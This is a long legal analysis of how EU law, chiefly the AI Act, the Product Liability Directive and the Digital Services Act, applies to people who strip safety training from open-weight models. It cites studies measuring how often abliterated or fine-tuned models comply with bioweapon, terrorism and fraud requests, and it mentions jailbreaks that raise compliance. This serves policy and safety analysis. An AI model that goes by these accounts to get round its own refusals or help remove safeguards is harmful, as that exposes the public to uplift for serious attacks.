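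A deployer, meaning someone who uses a system under their own authority, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of generating such material. Recital 12 clarifies that lawful use is allowed even if the provider failed to add safeguards it should have added. This fits the view that the law should regulate what people do with a model.

The ban clearly covers the operator of a nudification app. It probably doesn't cover the author of a fine-tuned image model who publishes only the weights, because every part of the ban refers to an AI *system*. If one of the two conditions is met, it would cover the same author after they add an interface and release a ready-to-run program, or open a website where visitors can use the model. One person can be both author and operator.

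| Person | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Author who publishes only the weights of a fine-tuned image model | Probably not |
| Author who publishes the model as part of a ready-to-run program | Yes, as a provider, if one of the two conditions is met |
| Operator of a nudification app | Yes, as a provider |
| Business that uses a system to make such images | Yes, as a deployer |
| Private individual who makes such images at home | Probably not, though criminal law may apply |

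The last row follows from the Act's definition of "deployer", which excludes personal, non-professional activity. An authority could argue that abusing somebody else's image is not purely personal, but criminal prosecution would be more direct if national law makes the conduct an offence.

The gap for authors is awkward because people can easily load published weights into widely available image software. An authority might argue that weights made for a particular program are effectively part of a system. Recital 12 mentions "open-source releases", but as a way of distributing AI systems, so it gives this argument only limited support. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) asked in October for the ban to also cover misuse of open-weight models, which suggests that they considered the existing text insufficient.

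It is also unclear whether the provider of an original image system must guard against stripping. The provider's safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, but only if the circumvention requires no "significant technical modification". If "significant" refers to effort, running a public script for a few minutes may not be significant, and a provider that releases an image system openly would need safeguards that survive such a script. If it refers to the effect on the system, removing all refusals is significant, and the provider would not have to prevent it. The second reading is easier to reconcile with open release, which the recital expressly accommodates. However, someone who releases a stripped system cannot rely on this condition, because users do not need to modify that system further.

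The Commission may settle some of these questions in guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on a draft when the ban took effect, with comments due by 8 January 2027.

Breaking the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ app but apps still online* (2026), though that is too soon to judge the ban. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission has also been questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach people through their platforms.

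### Liability for harm

Someone harmed by an AI product can seek compensation without waiting for a regulator. The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must transpose it into national law by the same date.

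The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore normally does not cover someone who strips a model's safeguards as a hobby and uploads the result for free under an open licence. Charging for the model would make the supply commercial, and asking for personal data in return usually would too. The AI Act's rules on models also depend on commercial activity, but that is a separate legal question.

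If a company builds the hobbyist's model into a paid product, it can be liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. This is close to what supporters of regulating products want, because the company chose the model, earns money from it and is easier to sue than the hobbyist. The liability also gives the company a reason to test a stripped model or avoid it.

Liability can also pass to a modifier. Under Article 8(2) of the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg propose matching this to the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. The Directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product safety law where such rules exist, and they consider the AI Act the most specific law for AI. Their proposal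 would prevent a company from being a provider under one law and a mere user under the other.

For models, the proposal is vulnerable because it relies on applying Article 25 by analogy. If a court rejected the analogy, it might turn to the General Product Safety Regulation. As Hacker and Holweg describe that law, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, alters the hazard or raises the risk, and was not made by the end user. The more carefully the original developer considers stripping in its risk assessment, the easier it could become for the person who strips the model to argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial.

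Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the original provider and the modifier by comparing the two models' outputs. If the original model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier would be liable. If the original produces it too, the original provider would be liable, and if both contributed, they may be liable together. The invented chat model complied with 4 of 100 harmful requests before stripping and 96 afterwards. The modification explains most of the compliance, but because the original's rate is not zero, the modifier could argue that the original provider shares the blame. The result could depend on whether the original ever answered the particular request that led to the harm.

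The Directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of consumers' data. It does not cover a rejected job applicant's discrimination claim or damage to the reputation of someone shown in a fake intimate image. These cases fall under national law, which usually requires the claimant to show that someone breached a duty of care. A breach of the AI Act can help the claimant in some countries, including Germany, where victims can claim damages for breaches of laws that protect individuals.

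National courts can also expect companies to act once they know about a problem. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps against defamatory autocomplete suggestions after learning of them. They expect courts to apply the same idea to companies that modify generative models or make them publicly accessible. A company running a chat service on a safety-stripped model could then be liable if it ignored complaints about a particular kind of harmful answer.

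### What a repository must do about a stripped model

Most people get stripped models from repositories, which the Digital Services Act covers as hosting services. A host is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts promptly once it finds out. It must let anyone report allegedly illegal content and must decide on the reports carefully, but it does not have to search everything its users upload. Larger repositories that make files available to the public have further duties as online platforms, such as handling complaints and suspending users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

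A stripped model is not necessarily illegal content under the Digital Services Act, which does not define what is illegal and relies on other EU and national laws for that. If someone reports that a text model no longer refuses harmful requests, the host can reply that no law prohibits publishing such a model. The report would be stronger if the uploader were a provider under the AI Act and had ignored its duties, because supplying the model that way would then break EU law. But the host would then face the question about small modifications that this view was meant to avoid.

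A ready-to-run nudification program is a clearer case because supplying it can breach Article 5. A repository can also ban stripped models in its own terms, whether or not they are illegal. It must then apply those terms carefully and objectively, and tell the uploader why it removed a model.

Very large platforms must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from their services, including risks to public security and of gender-based violence. A repository would have this duty only if it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union and the Commission designated it. Such a repository might have to assess the risk from easy access to safety-stripped models, even if each file were legal.

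Shultz and colleagues show that these rules achieve little when harmful material is on small sites. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. For 22 members, a site displayed a personal page with a link to a nudification tool. The sites were small, often outside the EU, and covered only by the duty to respond to reports. Search results for ten members still included a site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

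Their proposals would extend the approach to more companies. App stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars would have to check whom they serve, and search engines would have to remove every result for a seized site. These measures could work against a commercial nudification service, which needs customers and payments. They would do less about a free model file, because someone who has downloaded it no longer needs those companies.

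### When there is no product, victim or notice

All these rules depend on somebody offering a product, suffering harm or reporting a file. Suppose someone downloads a safety-stripped model, runs it offline on a home computer and asks it how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily. Nobody has sold anything, the user is probably not a deployer under the AI Act, and the repository may have had no legal reason to remove the file. No one else can see the conversation, so an attack may be the first sign of misuse.

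The same problem arises with less extreme harms. A man can make fake intimate images of a colleague on his own computer without an app, and she cannot complain about images she has never seen. If he later shares them, she can report the posts and may have claims against him, but only after the harm has begun.

Supporters of this view can answer that criminal law already covers many dangerous uses, including preparing an attack, and that police investigate people who plan crimes with ordinary tools. They can add that large-scale abuse usually needs a website, advertising or payments, which authorities can trace. Restricting the weights would also affect researchers and writers who harm nobody.

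How convincing this view is depends on the harm. A biased recruiting tool affects many applicants in similar ways, so complaints and tests can reveal the problem, and later decisions can improve. A nudification service seriously harms each victim, but closing it can still protect others. For a single attack that kills thousands of people, fines and compensation come too late. With that kind of risk, the model's publication may be the last point at which the law can act on an identifiable party, and the rules for uses, products and hosts mostly apply afterwards.

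## Does stripping safety training change a model's systemic risk?

Systemic risk is the only part of the significant-change test that stripping a model is likely to meet, so it mainly determines whether the person who strips a model owes safety duties when publishing it. Lawyers can read "systemic risk" in two ways. On the *capability reading*, the risk lies in what a model can do, so a stripped copy is as risky as the original. On the *likelihood reading*, the risk also depends on how likely harm is, so removing the model's refusals raises the risk.

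### The capability reading

Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which are in the model's weights. If a model learned dangerous biology during training, that knowledge remains in the weights whether or not the model later learned to refuse questions about it.

The Commission's rules on classification support this reading. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk. Under section 2.3.3 of the Guidelines, it can use benchmark results or forecasts to try to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on existing or planned safeguards. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards "still poses systemic risks", which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The rule also stops a provider from using refusals to take its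 model out of the systemic-risk class and then removing them once the Article 55 duties no longer apply.

By the same logic, if adding refusals cannot take a model out of the class, removing them cannot put one in.

Annex XIII of the Act supports the same conclusion. Its criteria for designating a model below the compute threshold are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach among businesses and other users. None of them concerns refusals. Abliteration leaves the parameter count and the original training unchanged and usually has little effect on standard test scores. The Annex presumes a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, and a newly stripped copy has none. Applying the criteria to the copy would therefore give the same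 result as for the original, or a lower one.

### The likelihood reading

Article 3(2) of the Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 3(65), which defines "systemic risk", narrows the kind of risk but does not replace that definition. A model that answers every dangerous request makes harm more probable than one that refuses most of them, even if both contain the same knowledge.

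The duty to mitigate in Article 55 would also make little sense if safeguards never lowered systemic risk. Refusals, filters and account bans do not remove capabilities, yet they are among the main measures providers use. The passage of the Guidelines that excludes safeguards from classification allows providers to count them towards their Article 55 duties. The Commission therefore accepts that a model classified as having systemic risk can pose more or less of it.

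Recital 110 of the Act lists factors that influence systemic risks, including conditions of misuse, release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails". Supporters of the likelihood reading can cite this as proof that guardrails matter. Supporters of the capability reading can reply that the recital refers to the *potential* to remove them, which exists from the day a developer publishes an open-weight model. On that view, stripping the model only realises a risk that the original already carried.

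That reply is the best argument against holding the modifier responsible, but it is overstated. A would-be attacker must know that stripping is possible, learn how to do it and have suitable hardware, until someone publishes a stripped copy that the attacker can simply download. The original model's risk may have included the chance of such a publication, but the probability of harm still rises when it happens.

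### Which reading fits the test

Risk managers distinguish between inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and residual risk, the level that remains with safeguards in place. The Commission classifies models by inherent risk, while the duty to mitigate is meant to reduce residual risk. The significant-change test refers only to a change in "systemic risk", without specifying whether that risk is inherent or residual.

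The residual-risk reading is better. The test lists systemic risk alongside capabilities, which would add little if risk changed only when capabilities did. Risk can also change with a model's reach, which could explain the separate mention under the capability reading, but modifying a model does not by itself give it more users. The classification rule does not settle the question, because it determines only whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A stripped copy of a systemic-risk model can remain in that class while its risk rises considerably.

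However, the two readings lead to the same result for models without high-impact capabilities, because these models have no systemic risk that removing their safety training could increase.

### How much more often stripped models comply

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 chat models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters with versions whose safeguards they had removed, measuring willingness and knowledge separately. To measure willingness, they asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and another language model judged whether the tested model complied. To measure knowledge, they used harmless multiple-choice questions on related biology. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would tend to refuse.

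Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, both before and after.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of requests it complies with. For example, a model with 85% accuracy that complies with 4% of requests scores 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034. If it complies with 95% after stripping, it scores 0.81. A small model with 55% accuracy would score only 0.52 at the same compliance rate. This is why they found that the gap between original and stripped models widens with size.

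The formula depends on the likelihood reading, since it counts willingness as part of the danger. It also gives only a rough estimate. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25, because random guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. The researchers add that the score may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

The largest model in the experiment, Llama 3.1-405B, matters most for the legal question because it is the only one above the systemic-risk threshold. Because of hardware limits, Dombrowski and colleagues removed its safeguards only by fine-tuning, and they used a compressed version of the model.

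*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study in the journal Future Internet, compared 20 stripped models that other people had published with five unmodified models. The test used 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulation. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades matched the study author's 99.7% of the time on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

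The difference of about 61 percentage points is an imperfect measure of the effect of stripping, because the study did not test the original of every modified model. One poorly guarded model, which complied with 39% of requests, also raised the average for the unmodified group. The other four averaged about 14%. Many requests, such as those about Chinese rules on social stability, had little to do with systemic risk. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, which are closer to the Act's concerns, rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

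In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reported on a pilot of its counter-terrorism benchmark. His team graded nearly 2,500 responses from four closed and 23 open-weight models, including two stripped of their safety training. The stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The team also tested their standard counterparts, but the article gives no separate rates for them, so readers cannot calculate how much the stripping changed compliance.

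The pilot also showed that intact safeguards can be unreliable. About a third of all responses gave real help with an attack beyond what an ordinary search would provide. Average compliance with the same requests rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones, since the best-ranked models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor because the team asked only single questions in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse.

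Journalists have produced more vivid but weaker evidence. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) carries the Financial Times's account of its tests with the AI safety group Alice. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the stripped model answered questions on topics the original had refused to discuss. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 also responded to requests about a chemical attack and card fraud. The account gives no compliance rates, so it shows that such answers are possible but not how common they are. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before release.

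The weaker the original model's safeguards, the less difference stripping them makes. When British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, CTC Sentinel reports. It reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Stripping Kimi K3 might therefore change its cyber risk only slightly, whereas stripping an equally capable but well-guarded model would change it a great deal. This is awkward for the likelihood reading, because the modifier's status would depend partly on how carefully another company had trained the original model.

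### Whether stripping damages a model's abilities

On the capability reading, stripping matters only if it changes what a model can do. It barely changes scores on general-knowledge tests. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. After their refusals were removed, four models scored slightly higher and two slightly lower. The largest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%, and the other five models changed by less than one point.

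Harder tests give a different result. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four step-by-step reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other difficult reasoning tasks. The stripped versions did worse than the originals in all but two comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. A model that originally scored 60% would typically fall to between 57% and 42%.

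The method used to strip safety training also affects how well a model answers harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for larger models, while editing the weights hardly changed the ratings. The loss had not shown up on multiple-choice tests. Among the published models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, only 2.6% of responses were nonsensical and another 0.6% were errors, but the study did not include a general ability test.

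A supporter of the capability reading could therefore argue that stripping sometimes lowers systemic risk. If a model only just ranked among the most advanced, a 30% drop in its reasoning scores might take it out of that group. But a weaker model that always complies could still be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. The same edit might then lower systemic risk under one reading and raise it under the other.

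Refusals are also much easier to remove than the underlying abilities. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for deleting a specific ability from a finished model, using harmless facts and coding skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. To succeed, a method had to work after an evaluation had identified the ability, withstand later tampering and leave other skills intact. No method met all three requirements. For now, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability late can reduce the residual risk with refusals, but has no reliable way to reduce the inherent risk without harming the model.

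### How many stripped models there are

The number of stripped models affects the probability of harm, because more copies are easier to find and harder to remove. Published counts differ mainly because they include different things:

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An NPR report of May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories found by keyword up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
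| 10a Labs | Newly stripped models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of stripped models, same period | 8,164 |

The NPR figure appears in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), which gives about 600 for 2024. The report also cites a finding from NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, that abliterated models now outnumber those stripped by other methods. In April 2026, NCITE (2026) demonstrated stripped models to members of Congress, who received detailed answers to questions about attacks.

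The keyword count of 8,608 probably overstates how many models were stripped, because the search terms included "roleplay". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a language model to separate newly stripped models from repackaged ones. It counted 12,360 repositories, including merged models and harmful datasets, but only 28% of them contained a newly stripped model. People produced about 89 such models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months.

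Most of these models are far too small to raise a question of systemic risk. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size was about 8 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The 8,608 repositories had 43 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38 million for one popular small model, and one person can account for several downloads. The counts show that stripping is routine, but to assess systemic risk, a regulator would need to know how many stripped models come from originals in the systemic-risk class. None of these sources provides that number.

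### Choosing the comparison

Any measured change in risk depends on what a regulator compares the stripped model with. Suppose a stripped model gives useful answers to 80 out of 100 dangerous requests. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Compared with | Useful answers out of 100 | Increase after stripping |
|---|---|---|
| The guarded original, asked directly | 3 | 77 |
| The guarded original, jailbroken by a skilled user | 65 | 15 |
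| The pretrained checkpoint | 40 | 40 |
| A stripped copy that is already online | 80 | 0 |

Most studies compare the stripped model with **the guarded original**, which produces the largest change. This comparison fits an inexperienced user who asks a plain question and gives up when the model refuses, but it exaggerates the effect for anyone more persistent. In the counter-terrorism pilot, average compliance was 17% for openly harmful requests, and merely claiming a research purpose raised it to 42%. A stripped model with 89% compliance would be 72 points above the first figure but 47 points above the second.

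**The jailbroken original.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. If a skilled attacker can already get the same help this way, stripping mainly saves time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that jailbreaks take expertise and that providers can patch them, though patches work only on a hosted service, not on an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. Stripping therefore makes a small difference for experts and a large one for everyone else. In the invented example, if one user in ten can jailbreak the original, the original gives an average of 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 3 = 9.2 useful answers, and stripping adds about 71.

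If the developer has also published the pretrained checkpoint, a version without refusals was already available. Stripping the chat model then adds only the convenience of a chat model, and how much that convenience matters depends on the attacker's skill. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results do not show how large the difference is between a stripped chat model and a pretrained checkpoint.

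The fiftieth safety-stripped copy of a model may add hardly any risk, even if the first added a lot. But if every later modifier could rely on this argument, only the first would be responsible for the change, even if that person had deleted the file long ago.

A similar problem arises for the thousands of people who compress stripped models. Their copies have lost nearly all the refusals of the developer's chat model, but they are no more willing to comply than the stripped models they were made from. Compression can still increase the probability of harm. 10a Labs found that compressed copies keep stripped models available after the first upload disappears and make them easier to run on ordinary computers.

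The fairest baseline for the significant-change test is the original model as its developer released it, provided that testers account for the jailbreaks ordinary users would find. This comparison measures the modification's own effect and prevents modifiers from excusing their changes by pointing to similar versions that others have released. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should instead compare what people could do with a stripped version to what they can do with public tools alone.

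### What would settle the question for one model

A high compliance rate does not prove that the answers help anyone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines *uplift* as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, compared with using public tools alone. Evaluators must specify who takes part, which threats they cover, how they score the plans and how large an effect must be to matter.

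To test stripping, researchers could randomly assign non-experts to three groups. One would use only public tools, another would also have the guarded original and could try to jailbreak it, and the third would have the stripped model instead. Experts would then grade the plans in a secure setting, without knowing which group wrote them. The likely results would mean different things for the law:

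| Result | Likelihood reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model helps more than public tools | No significant change | No change |
| Both models help, and about equally | No significant change | No change |
| Only the stripped model helps | A significant rise | No change, unless its abilities also changed |

The last row shows why no experiment can determine which reading is correct, since their supporters could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether willingness counts. Only the Court of Justice can settle that question definitively.

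A trial could still settle the factual part, but it would need many participants to detect a modest effect. Suppose 10% of people using the original model, with its safeguards intact, produce a plan that experts consider workable. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 30% with the stripped model, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 62 people in each group. They would need nearly 700 in each group to detect an increase to 15%, which could still matter a great deal if the plans were for a catastrophic attack.

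A regulator might not need a new trial for every derivative if the original developer had already tested a version without refusals. If that version gave no material uplift, stripping would not significantly change the risk on either reading. If it gave serious uplift and the version with refusals gave little, the regulator would mainly need to check that the derivative had lost its refusals and kept the relevant ability.

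## Does publishing a derivative count as placing it on the market?

Even if the Commission could show that stripping a model significantly raised its systemic risk, the person who stripped it would be a provider only if they also placed the result on the Union market. Under Article 3(3), a provider must both develop a model and place it on the market, and someone who strips a model and keeps it on a laptop has only developed it.

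Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first supply in the Union, and Article 3(10) requires that supply to happen "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A derivative with only small changes may legally still be the original model. If it is, and the original developer has already placed that model on the market, uploading the derivative only makes the model available again, and the rules for models attach no duties to that.

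### What makes a free upload commercial

The European Commission lists the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing on the market. Its other examples include offering the model through an API or a cloud service and copying it onto a customer's own servers. The Commission says the examples must be read in line with the Blue Guide and each case assessed individually, so the repository example does not necessarily cover every hobbyist who uploads a model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) finds the examples useful but insufficient because they leave important questions unanswered.

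The Blue Guide, as quoted in *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Whether the context is business-related depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies the goods, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can act commercially, but "occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists" in principle do not count as commercial.

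The same guide cites the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under its recital 18, supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. If that also held for AI models, most free uploads of stripped models would fall outside the rules. But according to the guide, the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

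The AI Act's open-source exemptions are also a good reason not to transfer the idea wholesale. The Commission grants them only to providers who do not monetise the model. If unmonetised open releases were never commercial, hardly any provider would need the exemptions, so at least some free releases must count as placing on the market.

Some summaries of the law omit the commercial condition. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of developers on Hugging Face, states that "developers who release a GPAI must document it". The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes placing on the market as including non-commercial availability, which is hard to reconcile with Article 3(10) unless the firm means non-commercial use by the recipient. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a briefing from the law firm Weil, keeps the condition and explains that the test is whether someone makes the model available to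 others in the EU, not whether they sell it.

### Four publishers

If an anonymous hobbyist strips the safeguards from one chat model over a weekend and uploads it for free, the upload is fairly clearly not placing on the market. The Blue Guide's exception fits this person well, and recital 109 separately exempts people who develop models for non-professional purposes.

The answer is less certain if the same account publishes a safety-stripped version of every major release within days, takes requests and links to a donation page. The uploads are then regular, and the donations may point to an intention to earn money. Recital 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats donations as a possible sign of commercial activity if they exceed the costs. An authority could apply that test to models, but it would need to know how much the account receives in donations.

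Anonymity raises a smaller doubt, because the Act defines a provider as acting under its own name or trademark, and an uploader could argue that a throwaway username is neither. A court would probably reject this argument, since otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by using a pseudonym.

A university researcher who publishes a stripped model with a paper can also argue that the release is not commercial. Article 2(6) also excludes from the Act models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A stripped model kept in the laboratory for experiments on refusals clearly fits this exclusion. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* reads the exclusion more broadly, to include development "primarily aimed" at releasing a model as a scientific artifact.

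It is doubtful that an open release qualifies for the research exemption in Article 2(6). The exemption requires research to be the "sole" purpose, which is stricter than "primarily", and strangers can download the model for any purpose. Under Recital 25, product-oriented research similarly loses its protection once the model reaches the market. Article 2(6) is also awkward to apply to models because it uses the term "put into service", which the Act defines only for AI systems.

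A research-only licence would support the researcher's claim to a sole research purpose. But it is not a free and open-source licence, so the researcher would have all the documentation duties of an ordinary provider if the research exclusion failed and the release counted as commercial. Sharing the weights only with vetted researchers would be better evidence of a research purpose, because strangers can ignore a licence clause.

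The third publisher is a start-up that gives its stripped models away to attract customers, investors and staff. It almost certainly places them on the market, because it supplies them regularly as part of its business, and it makes no difference that they are free. The start-up could cite recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, but that argument is weak if it hopes to earn money from the attention. A non-profit laboratory that releases models for the public good is a harder case, because its regular releases suggest a business context despite its aims.

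A company that sells access to stripped models is the clearest case of placing a derivative on the market. Its customers pay for the service, and the Commission lists programming interfaces, cloud services and chatbots among the ways to place a model on the market. The company is a provider if it made a significant change to the model, but it may not be if it got the stripped model from someone else.

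### When one person strips the model and another sells it

Suppose a hobbyist removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and uploads the result, and a hosting company downloads it and sells access. On a literal reading, Article 3(3) makes neither of them the derivative's provider, even if removing the safeguards was a significant change. The hobbyist developed the derivative but did not act commercially, and the company selling access neither developed nor commissioned it.

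The European Commission could fill this gap by analogy with its rule for models whose developers exclude the Union market. Under that rule, a company that builds the model into a system becomes the model's provider, even though it didn't develop the model. The hosting company is in a similar position if it offers the model through a chat window. The analogy is weaker if it sells only API access, because it may then not have built a system.

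The company could not rely on the gap if it ordered the stripping, because it would then have had the derivative developed. It could also fall under the model rules if it made a significant further change to the model. A company that wants to stay outside those rules therefore has a reason to use derivatives that hobbyists have already published, without changing the weights.

### Uploads from outside the Union

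Being based in Texas or Singapore does not by itself exempt an uploader. The test is whether the upload supplies the model on the *Union* market. The Commission gives the example of uploading a model "for direct download on the Union market", but does not explain whether it is enough that Europeans can access the download page.

Under EU law, an ordinary product sold online counts as supplied in the Union if the seller directs the offer at customers there. It is not enough that people in Europe can open the website, and authorities look at signs such as languages, means of payment and delivery areas. This test gives little guidance for free model uploads, which have no price or delivery area and are often described in English whoever the intended audience is. The Commission would probably regard an unrestricted upload to a global repository as supply in the Union, because it wants all general-purpose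 models used there to comply. A company that sells access to a model and accepts European customers is clearly supplying it in the Union.

An uploader can try to exclude the EU, but one sentence in a licence may not be the "clear and unequivocal" exclusion that the Commission expects if the repository still lets European visitors download the file. A licence that excludes people by country is also unlikely to count as free and open-source, so if the exclusion failed, a commercial uploader could lose the open-source exemptions.

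### Weights, adapters, merges and instructions

A full set of weights is clearly a model, whether it comes from fine-tuning, abliteration or a merge. Other files are harder to classify because the Act defines a general-purpose AI model without defining an AI model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture, which is the exact computation that turns inputs into outputs. The paper treats several trained parts as one model if they have to work together to produce an answer. Under this definition, an adapter is part of a model because it consists of trained parameters and works only with the original model's weights.

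This explains what the user runs, but not what the adapter's author has published. The author may have supplied the whole modified model, since the download page names the original model and common software can combine it with the adapter. Or the author may have supplied only a fragment, which each user completes at home without placing anything on the market. The Commission's examples do not mention adapters.

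The first reading makes more practical sense because users can get nearly the same stripped model whether its author publishes the full weights or only the changes, as an adapter. The simplest form of abliteration changes the weights in such a regular way that an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model could take up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the full weights. But the second reading is closer to the text, because an adapter alone lacks the wide range of abilities in the definition of a general-purpose model. Someone who wanted to avoid becoming a provider could therefore publish only the adapter and reasonably argue that they aren't one.

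A merge is easier to classify but may have several authors. When individuals or organisations develop a model together, the European Commission usually regards the project's coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the group itself. That works for a consortium with a contract, but in a loose online group it may be hard to find anyone who coordinated the work.

Someone can also publish only instructions, such as a script, a set of prompts or a merge recipe. These contain no trained parameters, so the author has not published a model. A user who runs the script at home does not supply the result to anyone. Under the rules for models, neither the author nor the user is a provider. This is clear, although the user ends up with the same stripped model.

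A small program that changes a model's computation but not its weights is a borderline case. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* counts the architecture as part of the model, but leaves open whether a change to, say, the activation functions (simple mathematical steps between layers) creates a new model.

The paper cites a July 2025 analysis of the Guidelines, written by Holtman and Chin for the AI Standards Lab, on whether some modified models may be unregulated. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, which Chin co-wrote, traces the uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model. A better definition would help with adapters, but not when a hobbyist removes a model's safeguards and a company sells the result, because that gap comes from the definition of "provider".

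### What the open-source exemptions change

A modifier who has become a provider may still avoid some of the paperwork through the open-source exemptions. To qualify, the derivative must meet the conditions on licence, public weights and information, whether or not the original does, and the modifier must not monetise it.

The derivative's licence depends partly on the original's. If the original has a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, the modifier may publish the derivative on closed terms, but then loses the exemptions. The modifier cannot grant more rights than the original licence allows. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives Llama 3-8B as an example of a model without a free and open-source licence. If a derivative has to carry the same restrictions, the modifier cannot use the exemptions either.

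The information about use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. An upload with an empty description page would not meet this requirement. The limitations listed for a safety-stripped model should probably include that it rarely refuses requests.

The European Commission interprets monetisation broadly. Applied to a stripped model, its examples lead to these results:

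| How the modifier offers the model | Does it count as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free download with optional paid support | No |
| Free download alongside a paid premium version | No, if the free version remains fully usable |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | Yes |
| Available only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
| Download in exchange for personal data | Yes, unless the data serve only the model's security |
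| Sale from one microenterprise to another | No |

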